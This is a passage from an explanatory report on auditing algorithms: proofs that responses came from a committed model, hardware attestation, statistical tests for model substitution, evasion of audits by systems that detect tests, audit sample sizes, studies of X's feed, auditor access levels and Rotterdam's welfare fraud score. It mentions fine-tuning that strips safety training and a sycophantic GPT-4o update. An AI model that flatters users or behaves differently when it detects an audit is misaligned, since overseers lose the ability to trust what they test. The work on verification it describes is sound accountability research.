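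For the visa lottery, the department would publish commitments to the program, the applicants and the outcome, and prove that running the program on those applicants produces that outcome. If somebody challenged the result, a court could still order the department to open the commitments.

This shows that the department fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone in the same way, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. It doesn't show that the rule is fair. A program that put everyone born in January at the bottom of the list would pass this test, and so would a fraud score with prejudiced weights, provided that the welfare office used the same weights for every household.

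The proof also assumes that the committed list is accurate. The department could add invented applicants and give their visas to whomever it chose, and Kroll and colleagues say it is technically difficult to prove that no such entries exist. Leaving out a real applicant is easier to detect, because the department can give each applicant a receipt to check against the commitment. If the department refuses to open a commitment, nobody else can open it, but a court can assume that the contents would count against the department.

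Auditors can also use these proofs for some questions of substance. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a credit score that must not depend on the applicant's sex. The lender runs its rule twice, once with the sex reversed, and proves that both runs gave the same score. In 2024 Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its training data and model weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. The company can then prove the result of an audit calculation without showing the auditor the data or the weights. They demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, including audits for censorship and copyright. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies proofs of training to language models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Proving took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for each challenge of 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

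### Proofs that a response came from a particular model

A provider can commit to a language model's weights once and attach to each response a proof that those weights produced it. If an auditor has tested the committed weights, users know that the responses come from the audited model. To replace the model, the kind of change Facchini looked for, the provider would have to make a new commitment, which everyone could see.

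Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source system for this. One of its purposes is to detect a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. Two more systems followed within the month. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves a whole reply, including the random choice of each word and the point where the reply stops. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proves a random sample of the calculations behind a reply. The table compares all three with zkLLM, a 2024 system, using Solberg's figures for zkLLM and FlashProve.

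| System | Parameters | Measured proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion (16.2 billion used per token) | 223 seconds for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450.2 seconds for sampled checks | Designed to |

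These times come from different chips and from proofs of different claims. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the prompt. Still, proofs now work for models of commercial size, which was not true two years ago.

These proofs remain expensive. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request at public chip rental prices. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model completely. Sable therefore suits openly released models, or an auditor who is allowed to see the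 weights.

A provider doesn't have to prove every response. If a proof takes 90 times as much computing as a response, proving every response multiplies the total computing by 91, but proving one in a thousand adds only 9%. Someone other than the provider must choose which responses to prove, after the provider has sent them. If a provider used a different model for 5% of its responses, an auditor who checked 100 at random would have a 99.4% chance of catching it.

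The proofs also require changing the model. Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. The proofs need exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. The provider has to serve that version to its customers, or the proofs will sometimes fail even if the provider is honest. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the differences may matter little to most users. But an audit of the original model would not automatically apply to the whole-number version.

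FlashProve-Next avoids the replacement. The provider runs its model as usual and saves the intermediate results, and the proof checks some of them within a margin for rounding. If a fraction *f* of the calculations is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If half of the calculations are wrong, 20 checks fail to find an error less than one time in a million, but if only a tenth are wrong, they fail 12% of the time. By default, Song guarantees detection only when at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens break the rules. Lowering both thresholds to a tenth raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073, and the work grows about as fast.

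A FlashProve-Next proof shows that the provider holds a record of a run that fits its committed configuration and produced the response, but not which machine performed the run. The configuration includes the system prompt, so if xAI had committed to Grok's instructions, the outdated lines that another program added in July 2025 would have violated the commitment even though the weights were unchanged.

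Auditors who can accept weaker guarantees have a much faster option. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the record of a run, then reveals the values and weights along a random path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model. One path covers very little of the network, so the auditor relies on repeated checks and on penalties for a provider that fails one.

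### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can report which software they have loaded. This is called attestation, and in outline it works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes the means to check its signatures.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads.
3. A client sends the server a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the hash, so the server can't reuse an old answer.
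4. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the audited program.

The hash is computed from the compiled program, not the source code, so auditors who have read the source must compile it themselves and get an identical file. This is possible only if the programmers have set up compilation to give the same result every time. The hash must also cover the weights and configuration. Otherwise the welfare office could change the threshold and still attest to the same page of instructions.

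Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related use, in which encrypted data can be read only on servers that provide proof that they are trustworthy. The same mechanism can protect users' messages and show users which program is running.

Attestation adds far less computing overhead than a cryptographic proof. Song cites 2025 measurements by Cai and colleagues, in which running a language model in the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 chip reduced its output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. But the client has to trust the manufacturer's keys and the chip's built-in software, and to assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. That assumption is weakest when operators house their own servers. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue announced that they had extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel server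 processors they had physical access to. Attestation is therefore more convincing when an independent company houses the machines.

### Tests that need only the responses

An outsider can collect a service's responses without the provider's cooperation and test whether they look like those of the model the service claims to run. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared responses from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with responses from the weights Meta had published. Eleven services gave measurably different responses. This alone doesn't show dishonesty, since a provider may have compressed the model to run it faster. But customers who relied on an audit of Meta's weights were not getting quite the model the auditor had tested.

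These tests work well when a service has replaced the model for every request, but poorly when it has done so for only a few. Suppose the advertised model answers "yes" to some question 50% of the time and a substitute does so 70% of the time. Over 200 requests, the advertised model gives about 100 yeses, typically varying by 7 either way by chance. Full substitution gives about 140, which is easy to detect. If the substitute handles only 10% of requests, the expected number is 104, and the auditor would need about 4,900 requests to detect the difference reliably. According to Song, again citing Cai and colleagues, existing tests of this kind fail when the substitute handles 20% of requests or fewer.

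Honest services may also differ from one another in their default instructions or in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that earlier tests could not detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests once they allowed for such differences. Its own method uses how unlikely each response would be if it came from the advertised model. Changing the settings shifts all the responses together, but a substitute model produces individual responses that remain unusual at any temperature.

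*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests whether relays, companies that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models, serve the model they claim to. It also tries to identify any substitute model and estimate its share of the traffic. For its main test, a false alarm means rejecting a relay that serves the right model in a reference configuration, so the false-alarm rate doesn't cover honest relays with other settings. Statistical tests can give an auditor good reason to investigate, but unlike a proof, they can't certify that a particular response came from a particular model.

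### When an operator knows it is being audited

An operator could run the audited program for the auditors and a different one for everyone else. Volkswagen did something similar with engine software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from diesel cars driven on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, though both passed in the laboratory.

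The road tests worked because they measured the cars in normal use. An auditor of an online service can similarly send requests at unannounced times through ordinary accounts. This is harder with the fraud score, because the auditor would have to file false benefit claims.

Auditors can also use independent knowledge of what the answers should be. If the office reports that it visits tenants and homeowners at the same rate, a tenants' association that has kept its own count of visits can contradict it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée et al., 2025) shows that auditors should not rely on public data, because the operator can consult the same data and adjust its answers to match. Even when the auditor's knowledge is private, the operator can hide some unfairness before its answers become suspicious, and the paper measures how much.

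For past decisions, the auditor can compare the audited program's results with the decisions people received. The office publishes a commitment to each decision, and to the facts and settings behind it, on the day it makes the decision. Months later, the auditor picks 150 decisions at random. The office opens those commitments, and the auditor reruns the audited program on the recorded facts and checks the results against the households' own letters. If 2% of all decisions differ from what the audited program would have produced, the auditor has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one.

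For a program this small, the auditor can keep a copy and doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. Rerunning a large language model is harder, because the auditor needs the weights, the complete text the model received and the seed for its random choices, and must allow for small rounding differences. A mismatch in the welfare office's records could also have an innocent cause, such as a clerk correcting an address by hand, so the office should record those corrections.

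## Testing behaviour from outside

An auditor who tests the service people use doesn't have to prove which program is running. If the welfare office visits tenants more often than homeowners with the same record, a count of its visits can show this even if the published code is incomplete, unreadable or out of date. Such a test needs only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and observe outputs.

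Most audits of online platforms work this way. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, counted the methods in 176 peer-reviewed audits, some of which used more than one:

| Method | Audits |
|---|---|
| Scraping without a user profile | 87 |
| Scraping with a simulated user profile | 48 |
| Crowdsourcing | 32 |
| Repurposing a platform's own tools, such as its advertising system | 10 |
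| Experiments run by the platform | 3 |
| Code inspection | 1 |

Urman and colleagues say code inspection is rare because large technology companies seldom publish their code. They left out systems that the public cannot use directly, such as police face recognition, so the table doesn't show how often experts inspect government software like New York's DNA program.

The audits also focus on a few services and places. Google Search appears in 67 of them and YouTube in 31, but TikTok in only 5 and Instagram in 2. The United States appears in 100 audits, and 132 used material in English, but none used Hindi. A result from one country may not hold in another, even if the program is identical, because the program has different posts or pages to choose from.

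### Five ways to test without code

In a scraping audit, a script requests pages or search results and saves them. Sandvig and colleagues describe a journalist at The Atlantic who requested Netflix's category pages one after another and found 76,897 micro-genres, including "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". A script can easily run every day, so a scraping audit can keep up with changes to the system. But the script usually collects what the site shows to a visitor it doesn't recognise, and a personalised service may show its regular users something quite different.

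Sock puppets are fake accounts that a researcher controls, usually with software. The researcher chooses each account's history, so two accounts can be identical except for the news sources they follow. If both run at the same time, an update to the program or a big news story affects both and mostly cancels out of the comparison. The inputs are still a problem, because a hundred accounts cover very few of the histories that real users build up, and scripts don't act out of anger or boredom as people do.

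Crowdsourced audits rely on real people. In one form, data donation, volunteers share copies of what a service showed them, often through a browser extension. The auditor gets realistic inputs, including some that nobody would have thought to simulate. But the volunteers may not be typical users. Also, if conservatives and liberals see different posts, the reason may be the algorithm or their own habits. Sandvig and colleagues preferred to have testers do set tasks, such as searching for the same phrase from different countries, because this gives the auditor more control over the inputs.

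In a correspondence test, an auditor submits cases that are identical except for one trait. If nothing else differs, that trait must have caused any difference in outcomes. The economist Joanna Lahey sent employers in Massachusetts and Florida CVs for women aged 35 to 62. Employers were 42–46% more likely to offer interviews to younger applicants than to older ones, according to teaching slides from Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Facchini's startup pitches, which differed only in the founder's name and university, were the same kind of test. However, the test covers only the traits and cases the auditor chose, and a name that signals ethnicity may also signal social class.

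In a randomised experiment on real users, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a service. The groups differ at first only by chance, so a large difference between them later is probably an effect of the version. This is the only one of the five methods that captures a whole feedback loop, including how people react and how their reactions change what they see next. However, it is slow and expensive, and the researchers need some way to alter what people see. The operator may also change the service before the experiment ends, as Meta did in 2020.

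All five methods let the auditor test the interacting programs together without having to understand a complex program. The auditor still has to choose which inputs to try, and the result can become out of date. In a market, the other programs may also behave differently during the next test. An advert that reaches few women this week may reach more next week because a retailer has stopped bidding to show them its own adverts.

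### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the welfare office visits 10% of one group of claimants and 12% of another. The number of cases an auditor needs from each group to detect the difference is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the auditor would raise a false alarm one time in twenty if the rates were equal. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the auditor would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With 10% and 12%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 cases per group.

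An auditor who checks 500 cases per group will miss this difference about five times out of six. A finding of no significant difference therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how large a difference the test could have detected. The number of cases needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks, and telling 10% from 11% takes about 14,700 cases per group.

A correspondence test of a program can need far fewer cases. Suppose the office's program always gives the same result for the same claim, and changing "homeowner" to "tenant" triggers a visit for 2% of claims and never prevents one. An auditor who runs 500 claims through the program both ways can expect about ten pairs in which only the tenant gets a visit. If tenancy made no difference, there would be no such pairs. Even if the program were slightly random, the chance of all ten differences going in the same direction would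 be about 1 in 512, the same as ten coins all landing the same way up. In this example, about 400 pairs would be enough for 80% power.

Auditors often look for rare failures instead of comparing groups. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this is 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests. A service that handles a billion requests a day could have a failure rate below 0.1% and still fail almost a million times a day.

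The limit also applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. If the auditor sent 3,000 everyday questions to a chatbot, the result does not show how it answers people in distress.

The tests must be independent too, and posts from the same feed are not. If posts within a feed resemble each other with correlation ρ, and each feed supplies *m* posts, then *N* posts are worth only about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

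independent ones. Thirty accounts that collect 1,000 posts each have 30,000 posts between them, but with a correlation of just 0.05 these are worth about 590. To learn more, the auditor needs more accounts rather than more posts from the same ones.

### X's recommendations before the 2024 election

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 sock puppet accounts to study what X recommended around the US presidential election. Thirty accounts followed nobody, thirty followed left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, thirty followed their right-leaning and Republican equivalents, and thirty followed a balanced mix. From 2 October to 19 November 2024, a program saved each account's For You timeline four times a day, collecting 9.79 million posts in total.

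The study focused on posts from accounts that the puppets didn't follow. A chronological feed contains no such posts, so it can't serve as a baseline. The study therefore compared the partisan puppets with the balanced ones.

The accounts with no follows saw more right-leaning than left-leaning sources. Among the 20 sources that X recommended to them most, right-leaning ones made up 30.2% of exposure and left-leaning ones 12.9%. Among the top 100, the gap was smaller, at 31.4% to 20.8%. Partisan accounts mainly saw sources from their own side. The sources that X amplified appeared about 37% more in left-leaning accounts' timelines, and about 30% more in right-leaning accounts', than in those of the balanced accounts.

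"Exposure" here is an estimate. Ye and colleagues weighted posts near the top of the timeline more heavily, assuming that the first 20% of posts receive 70% of users' attention. They based this assumption on research into how views are distributed among the videos of a single TikTok or YouTube account, which does not measure how far people scroll.

The puppets never liked, shared or clicked on anything, so the study describes what X shows a new user who has followed a few accounts. Ye and colleagues did this to exclude the effect of feedback, but most people's feeds depend heavily on it. The six weeks were also unusually political.

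The study doesn't establish why new accounts saw more from the right. X may have favoured right-leaning accounts directly, or those accounts may have been getting more reactions in those weeks. Ye and colleagues also found that X amplified political commentators and influencers, most strongly for the accounts that followed nobody. They suggest X may do this because it reportedly gives priority to paid accounts, but they didn't test that explanation.

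### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Sock puppets can't show whether a feed changes people's opinions, because they have none. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, tested whether X's ranking affects real people's politics, without the company's help. The experiment relied on a setting that let users choose between the ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

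About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the ranked one. The experiment could therefore test what happened when some people switched the algorithm on and when others switched it off.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions about policy and current events (p = 0.004). Of the people who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share with a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 7.4 percentage points lower among those who switched.

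Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions, even though that experiment had about three times as many participants as the one that switched it on. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people had found conservative activists through the ranked feed, followed them, and kept following them after it was switched off. In a smaller group whose feeds they could inspect, switching the algorithm on led to 60% more posts by conservative accounts in people's *chronological* feeds. This may explain why Meta's 2020 experiment, which only switched the ranking off, found no effect on political attitudes.

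Differences between the two groups could also explain the contrast. People had chosen their original feeds, and those on the chronological feed were older, more educated and heavier users of X. The contrast remained after adjusting for such differences, but the groups may differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

The groups in the switching-on experiment had about 600 people each. By the formula above, groups of this size can reliably detect a change of about 7 points from a starting rate of 20%, but the change in views on the Trump investigations was 5.5 points. When a study is too small to reliably detect an effect, a significant result tends to overestimate it, so the sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction. The combined result for all the questions is stronger evidence than the result for any single question.

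Gauthier and colleagues also had to rely on most participants to report which feed they had used. About 85% said they used their assigned feed all or most of the time. Among those whose settings the researchers could check, 89% were on the assigned feed. The result is specific to one summer, a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

### Re-ranking feeds through a browser extension

The Nature study compared the two feeds that X offered. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead built their own ranking and applied it to X without the company's permission. They described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and Science published it as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

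Participants installed a browser extension that worked as follows:

1. When the user opens the For You feed, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server.
2. A large language model checks each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence.
3. The server marks a post as hostile if it expresses at least four of them.
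4. The extension shows the feed in a new order, after a delay of about three seconds when the feed first loads.

The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 election campaign, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. In one test, with 727 participants, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half. In the other, with 529 participants, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first test and rose by 23% in the second.

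Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw less hostility ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Participants also reported changes in anger and sadness in short surveys within the feed, but these changes had disappeared by the final survey.

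The intervals are wide. The researchers had planned for a 95% chance of detecting changes of 2 to 2.5 degrees, but with an interval as wide as the first one, the chance of detecting a 2-degree change is only about 50%. The findings are more credible because feelings moved in the predicted direction in both tests and the surveys within the feed gave consistent results. Nearly three quarters of participants reported no effect on their experience of X, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

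All participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a desktop computer and saw some political posts. The final survey came a day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The experiment measured the effect of adding or removing hostile posts, not whether X's own algorithm promotes them. Piccardi and colleagues think it probably does, because political posts get more reactions than others. Among political posts, however, the hostile ones got no more reactions than moderate ones.

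### Comparing the three studies

Ye's and Gauthier's teams both found that X's ranking favoured the right, as Twitter's own researchers had in 2021, but they differ on what a typical feed contained. In the ranked feeds of Gauthier's participants, about 17% of posts were conservative and 33% liberal, compared with about 15% and 32% in their chronological feeds. The algorithm boosted conservative posts more, but participants still saw nearly twice as many liberal ones. Ye's test accounts, which followed no one, were shown more conservative posts than liberal ones. Ye's team also collected its data more than a year later than Gauthier's.

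The two teams' seemingly opposite findings about left-leaning users can also both be true, because they used different baselines. Ye and colleagues found that X showed left-leaning puppet accounts less conservative content than it showed balanced ones. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological feeds, which reflect the accounts they chose to follow. A claim that an algorithm "creates an echo chamber" needs to specify which feed is the baseline.

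The studies disagree most sharply about hostility between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on it from either switch, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed it within a week. But Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of a particular kind of hostile post, while Gauthier and colleagues replaced the whole feed, which also changed how much news and entertainment people saw. They also combined hostility in one measure with party loyalty, which rarely changes within weeks. The two results suggest that a platform could reduce hostility by changing its ranking, but not that X's ranking was increasing it in 2023.

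### Outcomes and their causes

Kroll and colleagues doubted that testing from outside was enough. They wrote that looking at inputs and outputs tells an analyst "very little about why" a system treats people differently. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the law professor Pauline Kim accepted this but argued that auditors must still look at outcomes, because the causes of discrimination often lie outside the code.

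Kroll and colleagues suggested a remedy for a hiring program that wrongly scores women as weak candidates. The employer hires a few low-scoring applicants at random, sees how they perform, and corrects the program if they do better than it predicted. Kim points out that this works only if the employer measures performance fairly. If supervisors underrate women, or if harassment makes it harder for them to do their jobs, the performance of the women hired at random will seem to confirm their low scores. The program could be well designed and still discriminate, and the employer would discover this only by looking at who gets hired.

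The objection about causes still matters when someone has to fix the problem. If the welfare office visits 3% of tenants and 1% of homeowners, the cause might be the weight given to moving house, an error in the address register or a scheduler that prioritises nearby addresses. Each needs a different repair, and a count of visits cannot show which one is responsible. Mittelstadt makes the same point about personalised feeds, as do Bekavac and Mayer.

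However, outside tests can reveal more about causes than this objection suggests. Ali and colleagues showed, without access to the code, that Facebook's software treated adverts differently depending on their pictures. They changed one thing at a time and used images too faint for people to see. An auditor who can do the same with the fraud score could submit claims that differ only in tenancy, then claims that differ only in distance from the office. Sock puppets that only record a feed reveal less about causes, so Ye and colleagues could report a skew but not explain it.

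Kim and Kroll's group also disagreed about whether an operator may legally act on what an audit finds. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because almost everyone due for promotion was white. Kroll and colleagues inferred that the law might stop operators from correcting an algorithm after finding that it disadvantages a racial group, in which case an employer could be better off not auditing it.

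Kim considers this a misreading. New Haven had taken something away from particular people who had spent months preparing for the exam. An employer who changes a hiring program for future applicants takes nothing comparable from them, since they have no right to expect the old version. She cites a later case in which a federal appeals court let the city of Buffalo replace a police promotion exam, even if it did so partly to get a more racially balanced result. Her reading seems stronger, although the cases she cites are about exams, not algorithms.

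Kim's more recent work goes beyond audits. The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) reports that she wants to combine traditional anti-discrimination law with broader regulatory oversight of algorithms.

### Legal and practical obstacles

In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues worried that researchers could go to prison for scraping. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and prosecutors had argued that website owners decide what counts as authorised. One of the four had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Sock puppets seemed riskier because they also give a platform false information.

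The criminal risk in the United States has since fallen. Sandvig and other researchers challenged the law, and in March 2020 a federal judge ruled that creating fake job-seeker accounts for an audit would not violate it, even if a website's terms forbade them. The Supreme Court interpreted the law narrowly in a separate case the following year. But a platform can still sue for breach of contract or close the researchers' accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose volunteers were using a browser extension to share the political adverts they saw.

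Platforms have also closed the official channels that made testing easy. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, a year later. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court* notes that researchers audited Twitter so often mainly because its programming interface supported such studies, which it no longer does.

In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) sets out proposals from a British taskforce whose report she led. The taskforce wants clearer guidance from regulators on scraping, followed later by a safe harbour law protecting researchers who scrape in the public interest. It also wants standard procedures for data donation and, eventually, a continuous flow of data from volunteers instead of occasional downloads. Researchers need a legal right to access data that only the platform holds,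 because neither method would reveal it.

Ethics committees also have concerns, because a correspondence test deceives people, wastes their time, and can't work if they know about it. Sandvig and colleagues think detecting discrimination can be important enough to justify this, but they also recall a Columbia University professor who wrote to New York restaurants in 2001 falsely claiming to have had food poisoning. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued. Testing a program usually wastes less of people's time, but a fake job application may still reach a human recruiter.

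The three studies of X had neither strong regulation nor the company's cooperation, so Mittelstadt's 2016 view that audits were infeasible without them was too pessimistic. But the studies depended on features that X could remove. Gauthier and colleagues needed the option of a chronological feed, and Piccardi and colleagues needed people to read X in a desktop browser, because their extension doesn't work in a phone app. On one of Piccardi and colleagues' two recruitment sites, 4,293 people started the screening, but only 1,753 managed to install the extension and open X.

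## Access beyond source code: data, internal tests and the law

An outside auditor can show that the welfare office visits 3% of tenants and 1% of homeowners, but may never find out why. With a right to enter the office, the auditor could run the scoring system on any household, look at the old cases used to train it, read the office's own test results, and ask the official who set the threshold how they chose it.

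Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors of AI systems need this kind of access. They add a category called outside-the-box access, which covers information about how a developer built a system and how people use it. Source code is one of many items in this category.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
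| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test cases and manual attempts to make the system fail |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible answer | Faster searches for failures |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Gradients, interpretability and fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal test results and help from staff | Tracing problems to data or to people's decisions |

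### What the weights and the paperwork add

White-box access makes some tests far more efficient. Suppose the fraud score came from a neural network with 300 inputs, and an auditor wanted to know which small changes would raise a particular household's score the most. With black-box access, the auditor could score the household once unchanged and once with each input changed, for 301 runs in all. With the weights, the auditor could calculate the effect of a tiny change in each input all at once, using about as much computation as a few runs. These effects together are called the gradient, and an auditor can follow it step by step towards an input that makes the system fail. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks slowly estimate a gradient that could be calculated directly from the weights.

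An auditor who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them may remain in the model. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. An auditor who does the same can find out what a thief could do with stolen weights.

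The case for interpretability is weaker. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If it doesn't, black-box tests can show only that no examples of pandering were found. The auditor would have stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. But the auditor may have tried the wrong classifiers. A successful classifier would show only that the model's internal activity contains information about the user's politics, not that the model changes its answers to suit them. Researchers can still explain only part of what a large model does, so auditors cannot yet rely on interpretability.

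Documents and data can reveal problems that are hard to see in the weights. If records show that the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country, an auditor knows which social biases to test for. If the developer has already tested for racial bias, the auditor can spend the time on something else. Internal records also show what the developer knew. Expert testers had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which an auditor could have learned by talking to them or reading their notes, but not from the code or weights.

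Black-box access is still worth insisting on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum because it provides evidence about the system people use. The paper overstates this by calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves, since Volkswagen's cars behaved differently whenever they detected a test. But an auditor with only documents and weights can't be sure that they describe the running system, so wider forms of access should add to black-box tests rather than replace them.

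### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Developers object that auditors could leak a model or reveal trade secrets, and that a leaked model could help criminals. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection.

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and run the auditor's calculations there. The auditor might write tests using a mock model, then submit them to be run on the real one. Such a system is hard to design because harmless-looking results can reveal the weights. For example, an auditor who learns that an incoming signal is 2, and that the signal multiplied by a weight is 0.6, can work out that the weight is 0.3. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure that lets developers object to particular requests and has someone settle the disputes.

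Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's premises, with full access to the model but no way to take it away. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in this way. Finally, auditors who disclose secrets can face penalties under contracts and professional rules, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit those employees. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, and they concede that developers may find it harder to make outside auditors follow the rules.

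These are good answers to the objection about trade secrets. Privacy is harder to protect, because a secure room keeps personal records from leaving but doesn't stop the auditor from reading them. An operator can remove names, or let auditors run calculations that return only totals, but then auditors can't investigate an unusual case. A welfare office has faced this problem.

### Rotterdam's fraud score

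In 2017 the city of Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model to score about 30,000 people on welfare for their risk of fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the model, and the city took over its development a year later. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries for systems like this. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code, according to the group's *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

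The city released the material in stages, so the case shows what each piece adds. It first released the source code for training the model, a list of the variables, some performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes the work when the city had still not released the training data, and calls that work a "partial audit". About a year after the first release, when court action looked possible, the city handed over the trained model.

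The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts that summarised each variable. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city had accidentally included the underlying records, without names or postcodes, in the web page containing the charts. The reporters kept the records for their analysis, and the city later asked them to delete the data.

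The code showed that the training program builds 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person, and combines their results into a score between 0 and 1. It uses 315 variables, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' opinions. The code also contained a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. Officials confirmed that the city had never run this script, though they said they had run similar tests. Someone who had only the code might have assumed that the city had used it.

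Because they had the model, the reporters could run experiments. They made two copies of the records, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Like the city, they used the cutoff for the top 10% of scores to define the high-risk group. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in that group. When the reporters changed all the variables for Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in it as people with good Dutch.

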